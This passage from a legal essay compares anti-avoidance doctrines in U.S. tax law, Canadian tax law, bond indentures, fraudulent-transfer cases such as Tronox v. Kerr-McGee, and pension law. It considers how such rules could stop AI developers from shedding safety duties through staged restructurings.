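Judge Eid objected that the majority had given the word "relevant" almost no effect and had handed the government a "blank check". She read the older cases as interpreting particular words in the tax code, such as "reorganization" in *Gregory*. Other cases asked whether a taxpayer had really incurred a "loss", owed "indebtedness" or been the "owner" of property. In her view, the doctrine is relevant only if the provision that grants the benefit depends on economic reality or the taxpayer's motive. She would not apply it to choices that Congress or the Treasury left open for convenience, such as how a company is classified for tax purposes.

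This approach led her to examine Project Soy step by step. She accepted that courts could use the doctrine to ask whether the earnings and the gain were real, but she concluded that they were, because the earnings reflected the value of an actual telecommunications business. The government would have taxed the earnings if Liberty Global had sold on December 31, so it could hardly call them artificial because the company sold on December 28. The tax advantage came from the date of the sale, and the Supreme Court had let the taxpayer in *Cottage Savings* choose when to realize a loss.

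Her point about the dates shows a weakness in calling the earnings "artificial". The government has a better argument in the purpose of the 2017 law, which linked the deduction to the annual tax. Liberty Global wanted to count the earnings for the deduction after removing them from the tax. But this argument depends on a judge's view of how Congress meant the two provisions to work together, and Eid believed courts should not repair drafting mistakes. She would have sent the case back for the district court to consider the step-transaction doctrine, which it had not reached.

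Commentators also disagreed. Federal Tax Procedure's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) called the steps "farcical" and said the majority was correct. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit Affirms District Court Economic Substance Doctrine* complained that the decision gave no meaningful guidance, and Alston & Bird (2026) warned of risks for companies whose planning relies on the literal operation of detailed provisions. The criticism is partly fair, but because Liberty Global refused to argue about congressional purpose, the judges had little reason to explain how they would decide a closer case.

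### Relevance in Patel and Summa Holdings

Five months earlier, the Tax Court had considered the same word in *Patel*. Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas, formed two small insurance companies, known as captives, to insure his own businesses. The businesses deducted their premiums, and an insurer could choose favorable tax treatment if the premiums it received were below a set limit, then $1.2 million a year. The businesses paid the two captives just over $4.5 million during the years in dispute, and they kept buying commercial insurance against many of the same risks for between $68,000 and $106,000 a year. In 2012 Patel's assistant emailed to ask "what the max is that we can pay into the captive".

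The Tax Court held that whether the doctrine is relevant is a separate question from the two tests in section 7701(o), because otherwise the word "relevant" would add nothing to the statute. It expressly disagreed with the district court in *Liberty Global*, which had found no separate question. To decide relevance, the Tax Court looked at the kinds of transactions to which earlier courts had applied the doctrine. Many involved insurance, including one much like Patel's, so the court concluded that the doctrine was relevant. The arrangements then failed both tests. In May 2026 the court followed *Patel* in another case about a small insurer and upheld penalties of 40 percent, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026).

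Under *Patel*, a taxpayer can look up earlier cases, but the method works best for familiar schemes. Section 245A was new in 2018, so no earlier court could have applied the doctrine to that deduction. A judge who followed *Patel* in Liberty Global's case would have had to choose which earlier cases to compare it with. Courts had considered the doctrine in cases about transfers to controlled corporations, which resemble the third step, but they had also let taxpayers choose the date of a sale. That choice of comparison would probably decide whether the doctrine was relevant, much as the choice of boundaries decided the case in the Tenth Circuit.

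Both sides in *Liberty Global* also had to deal with *Summa Holdings* (2017), in which the Sixth Circuit had ruled for a taxpayer. The case involved two devices that Congress had created to reduce tax. They were the domestic international sales corporation (DISC), to which an exporter may pay commissions that escape corporate income tax, and the Roth IRA, a retirement account that grows tax-free but accepts only small contributions each year. A family's manufacturing company paid commissions to a DISC, which passed the money as dividends through a holding company to the sons' Roth IRAs. About $5.2 million reached the accounts between 2002 and 2008. The IRS treated the payments as dividends to the company's shareholders, followed by excessive contributions to the Roth IRAs. The Sixth Circuit rejected this recharacterization because, "by congressional design", DISCs were all form and no substance.

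Murphy distinguished the case on the ground that Congress had expressly authorized DISCs to act without economic substance. Eid replied that it was not obvious Congress had meant to let Roth IRAs own them, and that the Sixth Circuit had said such an oversight would make no difference. She is right about the Sixth Circuit, which considered whether the law allowed each component, not whether Congress wanted the combined result. But the dispute concerned the 2008 tax year, before section 7701(o) took effect, so the court did not have to apply that section's definition of a transaction, which includes a series of transactions.

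Liberty Global asked the full Tenth Circuit to rehear its case. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* reports that business groups supporting the request argued that the IRS could now challenge routine transactions. On August 17, 2026, the Tenth Circuit denied the request, with three of the twelve participating judges in favor. Eid dissented again and cited *Patel* in support. The ordinary deadline for seeking Supreme Court review fell in mid-November, though a justice can extend it. Unless the Supreme Court intervenes, the meaning of "relevant" may depend on where a taxpayer lives or has its headquarters, because the Tax Court follows the appeals court that would hear the taxpayer's appeal.

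### A two-year window for spin-offs

Section 355(e) avoids most of these arguments because it covers one combination of steps, a spin-off and the acquisition of either company. Congress enacted it in 1997, after companies had widely used a method that the Fourth Circuit approved in *Morris Trust* (1966). In that case, a state bank spun off its insurance business so that it could merge with a national bank, which could not legally run that business. By the 1990s, large companies were using the same sequence to transfer whole divisions to new owners without corporate tax, sometimes after borrowing heavily and leaving the buyer with the debt.

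The section applies if a spin-off is part of a plan under which one or more people acquire at least half of the parent or the subsidiary, by votes or value. An acquisition within two years before or after the spin-off counts as part of such a plan unless the company shows otherwise. If the acquisition was part of the plan, the section applies even when the spin-off had a genuine business purpose.

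The statute also specifies the tax, so a court need not consider whether the steps were really a sale by the shareholders, a dividend or a taxable merger. The parent owes tax as if it had sold the subsidiary's shares at market value, but its shareholders still owe nothing on receiving them.

The Treasury narrowed the presumption in regulations it completed in 2005. Apart from public offerings, an acquisition after a spin-off can be part of the plan only if, in the two years before the spin-off, the parties had an agreement, understanding, arrangement or substantial negotiations about that acquisition or a similar one. "Substantial negotiations" generally means that people acting for the company and the buyer discussed significant economic terms, such as the price. The regulations also add nine safe harbors, sets of facts under which a company can be sure that two events are not one plan.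 One protects an acquisition after a spin-off if the parties had no agreement, understanding or arrangement at the time of the spin-off, and no agreement, understanding, arrangement or substantial negotiations during the following year.

Suppose a parent spins off a subsidiary on March 1, 2025. The subsidiary's shares are worth $1 billion, and the parent's basis in them is $200 million. A competitor buys 60 percent of the subsidiary on June 1, 2026, fifteen months later, so the presumption applies.

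- If the parties first spoke after the spin-off, and the parent had discussed no similar sale with anyone before it, the two events are not one plan and the parent owes nothing.
- If they discussed a price in January 2025, gave up, and did not speak again until April 2026, the safe harbor protects the parent.
- If they discussed a price in January 2025 and resumed in September, that safe harbor is unavailable. The parent must prove from all the circumstances that the spin-off and the purchase were not part of one plan. If it fails, it owes 21 percent of $800 million, or $168 million.

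These rules are much easier to apply than the end result test, but a company can plan around them by delaying a conversation. The regulations have also made timing less important. Two events a week apart may be separate if nobody negotiated beforehand, while an acquisition three years after the spin-off can still be part of a plan if the parties agreed on it in advance. The statutory window therefore affects who has the burden of proof more than it affects the result.

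Section 355(e) also excludes an acquisition to the extent that no existing shareholder's percentage falls. If a company spins off a unit and the two later merge again under the same owners in the same proportions, nobody has acquired a new stake. A rule based on changes of ownership would therefore miss a restructuring that began and ended with the same owners, even if a duty had disappeared in between.

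### Canada's general anti-avoidance rule

Canadian courts had not adopted the business-purpose requirement. In *Stubart Investments* (1984), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a transfer of a profitable business to a sister company could not be disregarded just because its only purpose was to use the sister's tax losses. Parliament enacted the general anti-avoidance rule four years later, in section 245 of the Income Tax Act.

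A Canadian court asks three questions under the rule. It first asks whether there was a tax benefit, and then whether the benefit came from an "avoidance transaction". Since 2024, that has meant a transaction with tax saving as one of its main purposes, whereas previously tax saving had to be the primary purpose. Finally, the court asks whether the transaction misused the provisions the taxpayer relied on or abused the Act as a whole. To answer this, it works out why Parliament enacted a provision and whether the result defeats that aim. A taxpayer can therefore act purely to save tax and still win, if Parliament meant to allow the saving.

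The avoidance transaction may be one step in a series. Canadian courts treat steps as a series when someone planned them in advance to produce a final result. Another section of the Act extends the series to any related transaction completed "in contemplation" of it, and the Supreme Court of Canada has held that the related transaction can come after the series as well as before it. In *Copthorne* (2011), a corporate group wanted to merge a parent and its subsidiary. A direct merger would have cancelled about C$67 million of the subsidiary's paid-up capital, which a company can return to its shareholders without tax. The parent first sold the subsidiary to its own foreign owner, which made the two sister companies and allowed them to merge without losing that capital. The group redeemed shares more than a year later, in circumstances it had not foreseen at the time of the merger. The court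 included the redemption in the series because it was done in relation to the earlier steps, and held that the series as a whole was abusive.

*Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) shows that the abuse test can apply to a taxpayer that stays just outside a definition. A struggling Vancouver company that researched drugs and food additives had about C$90 million of unused losses and other tax deductions and credits. Canadian law restricts a company's use of old losses after a person or group acquires control of it, unless the company continues the same or a similar business. Control here ordinarily means having enough votes to elect a majority of the directors.

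In 2008 the company agreed to a deal with Matco, an investment firm. The company moved its existing business to a new parent company, leaving a shell with the tax losses. Matco paid C$3 million for a debenture that it could convert into 35 percent of the shell's voting shares and all its non-voting shares, together 79 percent of the equity. Matco also guaranteed the new parent at least C$800,000 for its remaining shares in the shell. In return, the shell and its parent promised to get Matco's consent before taking most significant actions. Matco then found a new business for the shell, which raised C$100 million from the public in 2009 and invested it in corporate debt. The shell, renamed Deans Knight, set the old losses against its investment income.

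Matco never held a majority of the votes, so nobody had acquired control as the law defined it. The Supreme Court of Canada nevertheless ruled against Deans Knight, seven to one. Justice Rowe concluded that Parliament wanted to stop unrelated people from acquiring a company to use its losses in another business. Matco had obtained the equivalent of control by contract, and almost nothing of the old company remained except its losses. He left the voting test as it was, but held that the company had used it in a way that defeated its purpose.

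Justice Côté dissented, arguing that Parliament had deliberately chosen a test based on votes and that taxpayers were entitled to rely on it. This objection is strong because Parliament used broader definitions of control elsewhere in the Act. The majority can reply that careful planners will try to avoid a precise definition, and that an anti-avoidance rule would do little if it applied only where a definition already did. The same technique could defeat any law that attaches duties to control but defines control only by votes.

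### Certainty, reach and burden of proof

The three statutes allocate the risk of error differently, as the table shows.

| | Section 7701(o) | Section 355(e) | Canada's general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it joins steps | "Transaction" includes a series, with no further test | Presumes a plan if an acquisition falls within two years of the spin-off | Steps planned together, plus related steps completed in contemplation of them |
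| What it covers | Federal income tax benefits, where the doctrine is relevant | Spin-offs combined with an acquisition of at least half of either company | Any benefit under the Income Tax Act |
| Who must prove what | Usually the taxpayer, but the IRS on new matters it raises in court | The company must disprove a plan | The taxpayer must disprove a benefit or tax purpose; the government must show abuse |
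| Tax result | Denial of the benefit | Tax on the parent as if it had sold the subsidiary | Whatever is reasonable in order to deny the benefit |
| Penalty specific to the rule | 20 or 40 percent of the unpaid tax | None | 25 percent of the tax benefit, avoidable by disclosure |

Statutes that give companies more certainty reach fewer schemes. A company can check most of section 355(e) against a calendar and a record of its negotiations, but the section would not have applied to Project Soy, which involved no spin-off. Sections 7701(o) and 245 can reach schemes that no drafter foresaw, but a company may not learn their limits until a court decides its case. In the United States, it may then owe a penalty even if it acted in good faith.

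The Tenth Circuit's version of "relevance" is close in substance to Canada's abuse test, since both depend on whether the taxpayer obtained something the legislature did not intend. But in Canada the government must identify the provision's purpose and show that the transaction clearly defeated it. If the answer is doubtful, the taxpayer wins. Section 7701(o) does not assign this burden to either side. The burden can depend on procedure. In *Patel*, the Commissioner accepted it on economic substance, while a company that sues for a refund, as Liberty Global did, ordinarily has to prove that it overpaid.

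The Canadian division of the burden of proof makes sense because each side proves what it is better placed to know. A company knows why it took a step and has the emails and board papers about it, while the government can research a statute's history at least as well as the company can. Section 355(e) follows the same logic on questions of fact, since the IRS was not present when the parties discussed a sale.

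## Staged restructurings that shed debts and contract promises

In a tax case, the government is usually the only outsider with much at stake. When a company restructures to leave a debt behind, it does so at the expense of a lender, an injured person or another creditor. Contract law helps creditors who bargained for protection in advance, and fraudulent-transfer law also helps those who never had the chance. Courts sometimes treat separate steps as a single transaction under both bodies of law, but for different reasons and with different results.

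### How a successor-obligor clause works

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. Its terms are in a contract called an indenture, which a trustee, usually a bank, enforces for the bondholders. Bondholders expect to be repaid from what the company's assets earn, so they lose if the assets move to another company without the debt. Suppose a company with assets of $1 billion owes $300 million on bonds. It transfers all its assets, but not the debt, to a new company and distributes the new company's shares to its own shareholders. The shareholders still own the business, but the bondholders now have a claim against a company with no assets.

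A successor-obligor clause requires whoever takes over substantially all of a company's assets to take over its debt as well. If the company breaks the clause, the bondholders can usually demand immediate repayment of everything it owes them. The clause also lets the company sell its whole business and be rid of the debt without asking the bondholders, as long as the buyer takes on the debt.

Indentures often leave "substantially all" undefined. Delaware's Court of Chancery has read the phrase in a corporate statute as "essentially everything". A company could therefore try to dispose of its assets in pieces, each too small to trigger the clause.

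### UV Industries sells everything in a year

UV Industries owned an electrical equipment maker, a brass company, mines, and oil and gas properties. In December 1978 it agreed to sell the electrical company, which had produced 81 percent of its operating profits that year, for $345 million in cash. In March 1979 its shareholders approved this sale and a plan to liquidate the rest, which UV had to finish within twelve months for tax reasons. UV then sold the oil and gas properties for $135 million. In November it agreed to sell everything it had left, including the brass company, the mines, and $322 million in cash and similar assets, to Sharon Steel for $518 million.

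Sharon Steel also agreed to take over UV's debentures, a kind of unsecured bond. The debentures paid so little interest that they traded below face value, according to Quimbee's *Sharon Steel Corporation v. Chase Manhattan Bank, N.A.* The holders therefore wanted UV to repay them in full, as it had originally planned. If Sharon Steel were allowed to take over the debt, they would have to keep collecting low interest from a company they had not lent to.

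The indenture let a buyer take over the debt only if it acquired all or substantially all of UV's assets. Sharon Steel argued that it had, since it bought everything UV still owned. In *Sharon Steel v. Chase Manhattan Bank* (1982), the Second Circuit rejected this argument and compared the purchase with what UV had owned when it adopted the plan of liquidation. Sharon Steel had bought 51 percent of those assets by book value, and the businesses it bought had earned only 13 percent of UV's operating profits, so UV had broken the indenture.

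Judge Ralph Winter, who wrote the opinion, worried that if only the last sale counted, a company could sell its good businesses one by one, pay the proceeds to its shareholders, and hand the debt to the buyer of whatever was left. But he accepted that companies also sell businesses in the ordinary course of trade, to make themselves stronger. Such sales are not part of a plan of liquidation, even if the company later decides to sell the rest.

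### Liberty Media gives away two-thirds in seven years

The distinction between a plan and ordinary business decided a much larger case. Liberty Media, led by the cable television investor John Malone, raised about $13.7 billion from bonds between 1999 and 2003, and still owed about $4.2 billion in 2010. Over the same decade it kept acquiring businesses and distributing others to its shareholders, some through spin-offs and others through split-offs, in which shareholders exchange some of their parent shares for shares in the subsidiary.

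| Date | What Liberty distributed | Book value | Share of Liberty's assets in March 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | International cable companies | $11.79 billion | 19% |
| 2005 | Stake in Discovery, a cable channel | $5.825 billion | 10% |
| 2009 | Stake in DirecTV, with other entertainment businesses | $14.2 billion | 23% |
| Announced in 2010 | Starz, the Atlanta Braves and a stake in Sirius XM | $9.1 billion | 15% |

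When Liberty announced the fourth distribution, a lawyer for an anonymous bondholder accused it by letter of a "disaggregation strategy" that moved assets out of the bondholders' reach. Liberty asked a court to declare that it was not breaching its successor-obligor clause. Everyone agreed that the fourth distribution, at 15 percent of Liberty's assets, was not substantially all of them, but the four distributions together came to 67 percent.

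The bondholders' trustee had good evidence. Liberty's managers had told shareholders in writing that separating businesses was now a core strategy, and Malone had called the first spin-off "the first shoe to drop". After the second spin-off, Liberty's debt lost its investment-grade rating. In 2009 Malone said Liberty had kept Starz and some cash out of that year's split-off to reassure bondholders.

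The Court of Chancery nevertheless found that there was no plan to strip the company. It applied the three tests from tax law, and the distributions met none of them. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed on September 21, 2011. Holland (2011), in *Bank of New York Mellon Trust Company, N.A. v. Liberty Media Corporation*, explained that New York law governed the indenture. He left open whether New York would adopt the three tests because he thought *Sharon Steel* was enough to decide the case.

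The facts favored Liberty because each distribution had been a second choice. It had tried to build an international cable business, but a German acquisition failed and the rest needed too much borrowed money. It had tried to gain control of Discovery or sell its stake, but its partners refused. DirecTV's charter prevented Liberty from taking control without offering to buy the whole company, which it could not finance in 2008. If any of these efforts had succeeded, Liberty might have kept the business involved. UV's shareholders, by contrast, had voted for the end result before most of the buyers were known.

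Liberty also had little reason to cheat its bondholders. Most of the debt was not due until 2023 or later, and Liberty was keeping QVC, the shopping channel that produced most of its cash. The seven-year span mattered less by itself. Holland cited *Associated Gas & Electric*, a 1944 decision that combined transfers made over three years because they were "parts of a single scheme".

The trustee might have lost even if the court had added up the distributions. The Court of Chancery did not have to decide whether 67 percent was "substantially all" of Liberty's assets, and the figure is a little artificial. It compares all four distributions with a 2004 balance sheet, even though one distribution was still only a proposal when the courts ruled and Liberty acquired its first stake in DirecTV after 2006.

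Courts have disagreed about when a series of decisions amounts to a single plan. In June 2000 the directors of Dexter, a Connecticut company with three main businesses, approved the sale of two of them on the same day. They intended to sell the third as well, and received an offer for it within a week. A rival bidder argued that Dexter was selling substantially all of its assets and needed its shareholders' approval for each sale. A federal court refused to treat the sales as one transaction because nobody had arranged the last one in advance. But UV had not found its last buyer at the outset in *Sharon Steel* either. The Court of Chancery, which considered the Dexter decision in Liberty's case, could not reconcile the two decisions and suspected that the federal court had simply distrusted the bidder.

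Bondholders who lose assets to a series of opportunistic decisions are no better off than those who lose them to a plan. Holland answered that bondholders can ask for more protection. A model covenant published in 1965 barred a company from transferring any substantial part of its assets if the transfer, "considered together with all prior conveyances", would materially harm the bondholders. Under that wording, the trustee would not have needed to prove a plan. The Liberty indenture did not include this covenant, and nobody had negotiated its successor-obligor clause. Holland read that clause as standard wording that should mean the same in every indenture, because investors who trade bonds cannot investigate what each company privately intended.

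This argument is persuasive for professional lenders, who can read an indenture and charge more interest if it protects them poorly, but it doesn't apply to people who never signed a contract with the company.

### Independent legal significance

Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, also has a doctrine of independent legal significance, which discourages courts from treating separate steps as one transaction. Under this doctrine, a transaction that complies with one section of the state's corporation law is valid even if another section would have forbidden the same result or attached conditions to it.

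The best-known example is *Hariton v. Arco Electronics* (1963). Arco sold all its assets to Loral Electronics for Loral shares, dissolved, and distributed the shares to its own shareholders. A merger would have had the same result, but shareholders who objected could then have demanded the appraised value of their shares in cash, a right they did not have in a sale of assets. One shareholder asked the court to treat the transaction as a merger. The Delaware Supreme Court refused because the statutes on mergers and on asset sales were independent and "of equal dignity", so a company could use either.

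*Cumberland* took this attitude in tax law by letting the owners choose the route with less tax. Corporate law starts from it, for practical reasons. When a tax court collapses a merger, the merger stays valid and only the tax bill changes. If a corporate court did the same, it might have to give shareholders a vote or a cash payment after the deal had closed, and buyers and lenders could not be sure that a transaction was valid until somebody had litigated it. The legislature also attached different safeguards to each route, and a court that treated the routes as one would be rewriting that choice.

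The doctrine does not stop Delaware courts from reviewing whether directors acted fairly. In *Schnell v. Chris-Craft* (1971), the state's supreme court held that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". But directors owe that fairness mainly to the company and its shareholders, so this review seldom helps a regulator or a creditor of a solvent company. Because the doctrine concerns statutes, a court can still treat separate steps as one transaction when a contract calls for it. In 1999, the Court of Chancery used the step-transaction doctrine to decide whether a spin-off and a merger counted together under a warrant, a contract that lets its holder buy shares.

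### When creditors can undo a transfer

Fraudulent-transfer law lets creditors recover property, or its value, that a debtor has put beyond their reach, whether or not a contract gives them that right. They must prove either actual fraud or constructive fraud. Actual fraud means the debtor intended to hinder, delay or defraud them. Constructive fraud means the debtor received too little for the property and was insolvent or short of capital as a result. It requires no bad intent.

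A debtor can disguise such a transfer by splitting it in two. The usual case is a leveraged buyout, in which the buyer of a company borrows the price and secures the loan on the company's own assets. Raymond Colliery, a coal producer in financial difficulty, mortgaged its assets to borrow $8.53 million from an investment trust. Quimbee's *United States v. Tabor Court Realty Corp* reports that $6.7 million went to buy out Raymond's shareholders. Taken alone, the loan looked like a fair exchange of mortgages for cash, but most of the cash left the company at once and the debt remained.

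The deal made Raymond and its subsidiaries insolvent. According to the case-summary website LSD.law, the lender had known what the loan was for and that insolvency was the likely result. The United States, to which Raymond owed tax, sued to set the mortgages aside. In 1986 the Third Circuit agreed with the trial court that the loan and the payment to shareholders were one transaction. On that view, Raymond had received almost nothing for its mortgages, so they did not take priority over its other creditors' claims.

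Nine years later, in *HBE Leasing Corp. v. Frank* (1995), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit set out when a judge may do this. A group of leasing companies had won a fraud judgment of more than $19 million against a family business and others, and most of it was unpaid. While the fraud case was pending, Clemence Frank had lent the business $250,000 and then $100,000 of her own money, each time taking a mortgage on its property. The business passed the whole $250,000 to her son, its majority shareholder, supposedly to repay his earlier loans. It spent about $60,000 of the second loan on lawyers for its co-defendants and the rest on other business expenses.

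In *Hbe Leasing Corp. v. Frank*, the court held that a judge may collapse two exchanges of this kind, and void the first, if two conditions are met. Go Syfert's database page for the case includes the text of the decision and lists courts still relying on it in 2026.

1. The debtor must have passed on what it received without getting fair value for it, or with actual intent to defraud its creditors.
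2. The person on the other side of the first exchange must have known about the whole scheme, or have known enough that she should have asked.

Frank lost her first mortgage because the court held that she should have asked where her money was going. She had been a director of the business until at least mid-1990, knew it faced a fraud claim, and knew that her son had lent it large sums. The court sent the second mortgage back to the trial court because the business might have spent that loan properly. If it had, there was no fraud even if the judge treated the steps as one transaction, because the business was no less able to pay what it owed.

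Neither condition appears in the three tax tests, which concern the relationship between the steps. The knowledge condition resembles the limit that Kwall and Maynard wanted after King Enterprises owed less tax because of a merger it may not have known about. The condition makes more sense in fraudulent-transfer law, where collapsing the steps can deprive an innocent lender of its security.

### Kerr-McGee and Tronox

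*Tronox Incorporated v. Kerr McGee Corporation* (Gropper, 2013) gives the fullest account of a company restructuring in stages to escape its obligations. The New York bankruptcy judge heard 28 witnesses over 34 days about a restructuring that had taken more than five years.

Kerr-McGee began in 1929 as an oil and gas company. It later mined uranium on the Navajo Nation, treated wood with creosote, a possible carcinogen, and made an ingredient of rocket fuel in Nevada. By 2005 it had only two businesses left. Oil and gas earned an operating profit of about $1.8 billion that year, and titanium dioxide, a white pigment, earned $106 million. But it was still responsible for pollution from its old businesses. It had more than 2,700 environmental sites in 47 states, spent over $160 million a year cleaning them up, and faced 9,450 creosote claims.

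These liabilities made Kerr-McGee hard to sell at a time when most of its competitors were merging. Anadarko, another oil company, considered buying it in 2002 but decided against it. Anadarko's staff estimated that future environmental costs would be in the billions and continue for at least 30 years.

Lehman Brothers, Kerr-McGee's investment bank, had been working since 2000 on a solution to the company's old liabilities. In January 2001 it advised that a spin-off could "isolate" the oil and gas business from them. Kerr-McGee then restructured in four stages.

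1. On December 31, 2002, the group moved its main oil and gas subsidiaries out of the old parent company and into a new holding company. The old parent, which kept the liabilities, merged into a new chemical subsidiary.
2. In spring 2005 the two sides signed agreements that made the chemical business solely responsible for the liabilities of every business the group had closed. They backdated the agreements to the end of 2002.
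3. On November 28, 2005, the chemical business, renamed Tronox, sold shares to the public. It paid Kerr-McGee $761.8 million from the sale and from new borrowing, and kept $40 million in cash.
4. On March 30, 2006, Kerr-McGee distributed its remaining Tronox shares to its own shareholders, which completed the spin-off.

A few months later Anadarko bought Kerr-McGee for $18 billion. Tronox cut its cleanup spending to about $90 million a year because it could not afford more, and filed for bankruptcy on January 12, 2009. It sued Kerr-McGee that May. Under Tronox's reorganization plan, a trust later took over the case for the benefit of the United States, eleven states, the Navajo Nation, people with injury claims, and others.

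Ineos, one of the bidders for the chemical business, had been willing to pay $1.2 billion for it without the old liabilities but only $300 million with them. Kerr-McGee refused any bid that would have left Kerr-McGee with some of those liabilities.

### The court's reasoning

The case depended on whether creditors could still challenge the most important step, the 2002 transfer of the oil and gas subsidiaries. Oklahoma law applied because the companies had their headquarters there, and it gave creditors four years to challenge a transfer. The four years before the bankruptcy included the share sale and the spin-off but not the 2002 transfer. Kerr-McGee argued that this transfer had been complete in 2002 and was therefore too old to challenge.

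Gropper disagreed for several reasons. The companies did not finish assigning the assets until 2005, and could not backdate an agreement at the expense of outsiders. Creditors also suffered no injury before the share sale, because the group paid all cleanup costs from a central fund until then. He then relied on *HBE Leasing* to hold that the steps were "a single integrated scheme" that Kerr-McGee had designed and fully understood. He pointed out that otherwise any company could move its assets, pay its bills until the time limit expired, and then cut off its creditors.

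Kerr-McGee replied that it had not committed itself to anything in 2002 and could have kept the chemical business or sold it. Liberty had won with a similar argument two years earlier, but Gropper thought the question was whether the transfer was part of a scheme, even if the company could have abandoned it later. The records supported him, since Liberty had tried to keep or enlarge the businesses it later gave up, whereas Kerr-McGee had meant to get rid of the chemical business since 2000 and was only waiting for the market to improve.

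Kerr-McGee also had a business purpose that would have satisfied many tax judges. Investors undervalued the company because they did not understand how oil and pigment fitted together, and two separate companies could each be better managed. Its lawyers had advised that it needed such reasons for the spin-off to be tax-free. Gropper accepted the reasons as sound, but none of the company's witnesses explained why separating the two businesses required the smaller one to take on 85 years of liabilities, including those left over from oil and gas operations. The same reasoning appears in the spin-off regulation's example of a parent that put cash into its subsidiary before spinning it off.

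Kerr-McGee's own documents made the case easier to decide. Lehman's drafts for the directors listed a clean break from the liabilities as a benefit of the spin-off, but the final versions omitted this. Another draft, from 2005, included a warning that the separation would be "complicated under bankruptcy scenario", and the chief financial officer had the phrase deleted. A company with more careful advisers would leave less written evidence. Its creditors could still allege constructive fraud, which does not depend on intent, but to reach an early transfer they would have to prove that it was part of the same scheme.

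A successor-obligor clause protected Kerr-McGee's bondholders, who were owed about $2 billion under indentures that included it. To satisfy their trustees, Kerr-McGee declared that the 2002 transfer covered substantially all of the old parent's assets, citing figures of 86.4 percent of assets and 83.2 percent of revenue. The new holding company took over the bonds. Polluted towns and people harmed by creosote had no such clause, and their claims stayed with the old company. At trial, Kerr-McGee argued that the old company had remained solvent because the chemical business was worth over $1 billion. Gropper observed that if this was true, Kerr-McGee's statement to the trustees had been false.

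The judge found both actual and constructive fraud. The bankruptcy code would have allowed the court to return the oil and gas assets, but all sides agreed that any remedy should be money. Cleary Gottlieb's *Bankruptcy Court Rules that Spinoff Was a Fraudulent Transfer* (2013) gives the range of damages as $5.1 billion to $14.5 billion. The range was wide because the judge had not decided how much Kerr-McGee could deduct for its own claim in the bankruptcy. In April 2014 Anadarko agreed to pay $5.15 billion, close to the bottom of the range, about $4.4 billion of it for environmental cleanup and claims.

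Companies have since found some protection in Section 546(e) of the bankruptcy code, a "safe harbor" that prevents a bankruptcy trustee from undoing certain payments made through financial institutions under securities contracts. Cadwalader's *Recapping and Reconciling Merit Management and Nine West* explains that in *Merit Management* (2018), the Supreme Court told judges to apply the safe harbor to the overarching transaction, not to each component. But in 2023 the Second Circuit looked at each transfer separately when deciding which companies counted as financial institutions. In September 2024, the same court upheld the safe harbor's protection of a 2006 recapitalization. The American Bankruptcy Institute concluded that professionals in that circuit can make a leveraged deal immune to challenge by structuring it properly. The safe harbor has an exception for actual fraud, but the exception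 covers only transfers made in the two years before bankruptcy, so Kerr-McGee's spin-off would have been too old for it.

### Money owed and duties of conduct

Every creditor in these cases sought payment. Only creditors can use the uniform act that Gropper applied, and a creditor must have a claim, which the act defines as "a right to payment". The United States qualified in Tronox's case because a government can clean up pollution itself and charge for the work. An AI safety duty is harder to turn into a sum of money, because no agency can follow a safety framework on a developer's behalf and charge the developer for it. A regulator that had already imposed a fine would be a creditor for the fine, but not for the developer's future compliance.

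A fair price also defeats most fraudulent-transfer claims, but it would do little to keep a duty of conduct in place. Suppose a developer sells its most capable model to an affiliate for $10 billion in cash, the model's fair value, and keeps the money. The developer can pay its debts as easily as before, so under *HBE Leasing* a court would have nothing to undo, even if it treated the sale and later steps as one transaction. But the developer may no longer control how the model is tested or who can use it, and only someone who controls the model can perform the duty.

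Successor-obligor clauses have a related weakness. They apply when a company transfers "substantially all" of its assets, because the share transferred roughly indicates the effect on its ability to repay. The unit that trains the most dangerous model might be a small part of a large technology company, which could transfer the unit without coming near that threshold.

Temporary gaps also matter more for safety duties than for debts. Gropper could say that Kerr-McGee's creditors suffered no injury between 2002 and 2005 because somebody kept paying the bills. If a developer moved a model away for a year and then merged it back, its lenders would probably lose nothing, but the people whom a safety duty protects would go a year without that protection.

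The money cases also bear on conduct. Kerr-McGee's separation agreement barred Tronox from changing the group's environmental policies for seven years. Tronox still fell behind, and the head of its cleanup division called its delays a "classic 'kick the can down the road.'" A promise to behave well means little if the company lacks the money to keep it, so a law that prevents a company from stripping its subsidiary of assets also helps to preserve the subsidiary's other duties.

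Contracts can also cover conduct directly. Liberty's indenture required a successor to take on "the performance of every obligation in this Indenture", which covers more than repaying the bonds. A customer or investor could negotiate a similar clause for a developer's safety commitments. But most people at risk from an AI system have no contract with its developer, just as Kerr-McGee's neighbors had none with the company, so only a legislature could write that protection for them.

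## Anti-evasion clauses in regulatory statutes

Legislatures have been writing anti-evasion clauses into regulatory statutes for decades. Such a clause has to define what triggers it, what purpose the company must have had, what a court or agency must disregard, and what consequences follow. American pension law, American merger law, the European Union's rules for online platforms, and an AI bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 each handle these parts differently.

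### Pension debts and "a principal purpose"

In a multiemployer pension plan, several employers pay into one fund under agreements with a union. If an employer leaves while the plan is short of money for pensions workers have already earned, the remaining employers must cover the gap. Before 1980, a departing employer could avoid paying if the plan survived for another five years, and many were leaving, as the Third Circuit noted in *SUPERVALU* (2007). Congress then created withdrawal liability, which makes a departing employer pay its share of the shortfall. Every business in the employer's controlled group, generally those with at least 80 percent common ownership, is liable for that entire share.

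A parent company that expects this liability has a reason to sell just over 20 percent of the subsidiary. Under section 1392(c) of title 29 of the U.S. Code, the pension rules apply "without regard to such transaction" if "a principal purpose" of any transaction is to "evade or avoid" the liability. The sale itself remains valid, and the buyer keeps its shares.

The Renco Group, an investment company, bought several steel mills in March 2011 through a subsidiary, RG Steel. By the end of the year RG Steel was losing about $1 million a day, and no lender would help without an ownership stake. Cerberus, an investment firm, agreed to lend $125 million in exchange for warrants to acquire up to 49 percent of RG Steel in two equal parts. Renco's lawyers then asked Cerberus to take the first 24.5 percent as shares immediately. Cerberus objected but gave in after repeated requests. The deal closed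 in January 2012 and left Renco with 75.5 percent. RG Steel filed for bankruptcy on May 31 and left its pension plan, according to the National Law Review's *Third Circuit Upholds Withdrawal Liability Arbitral Award* (2021).

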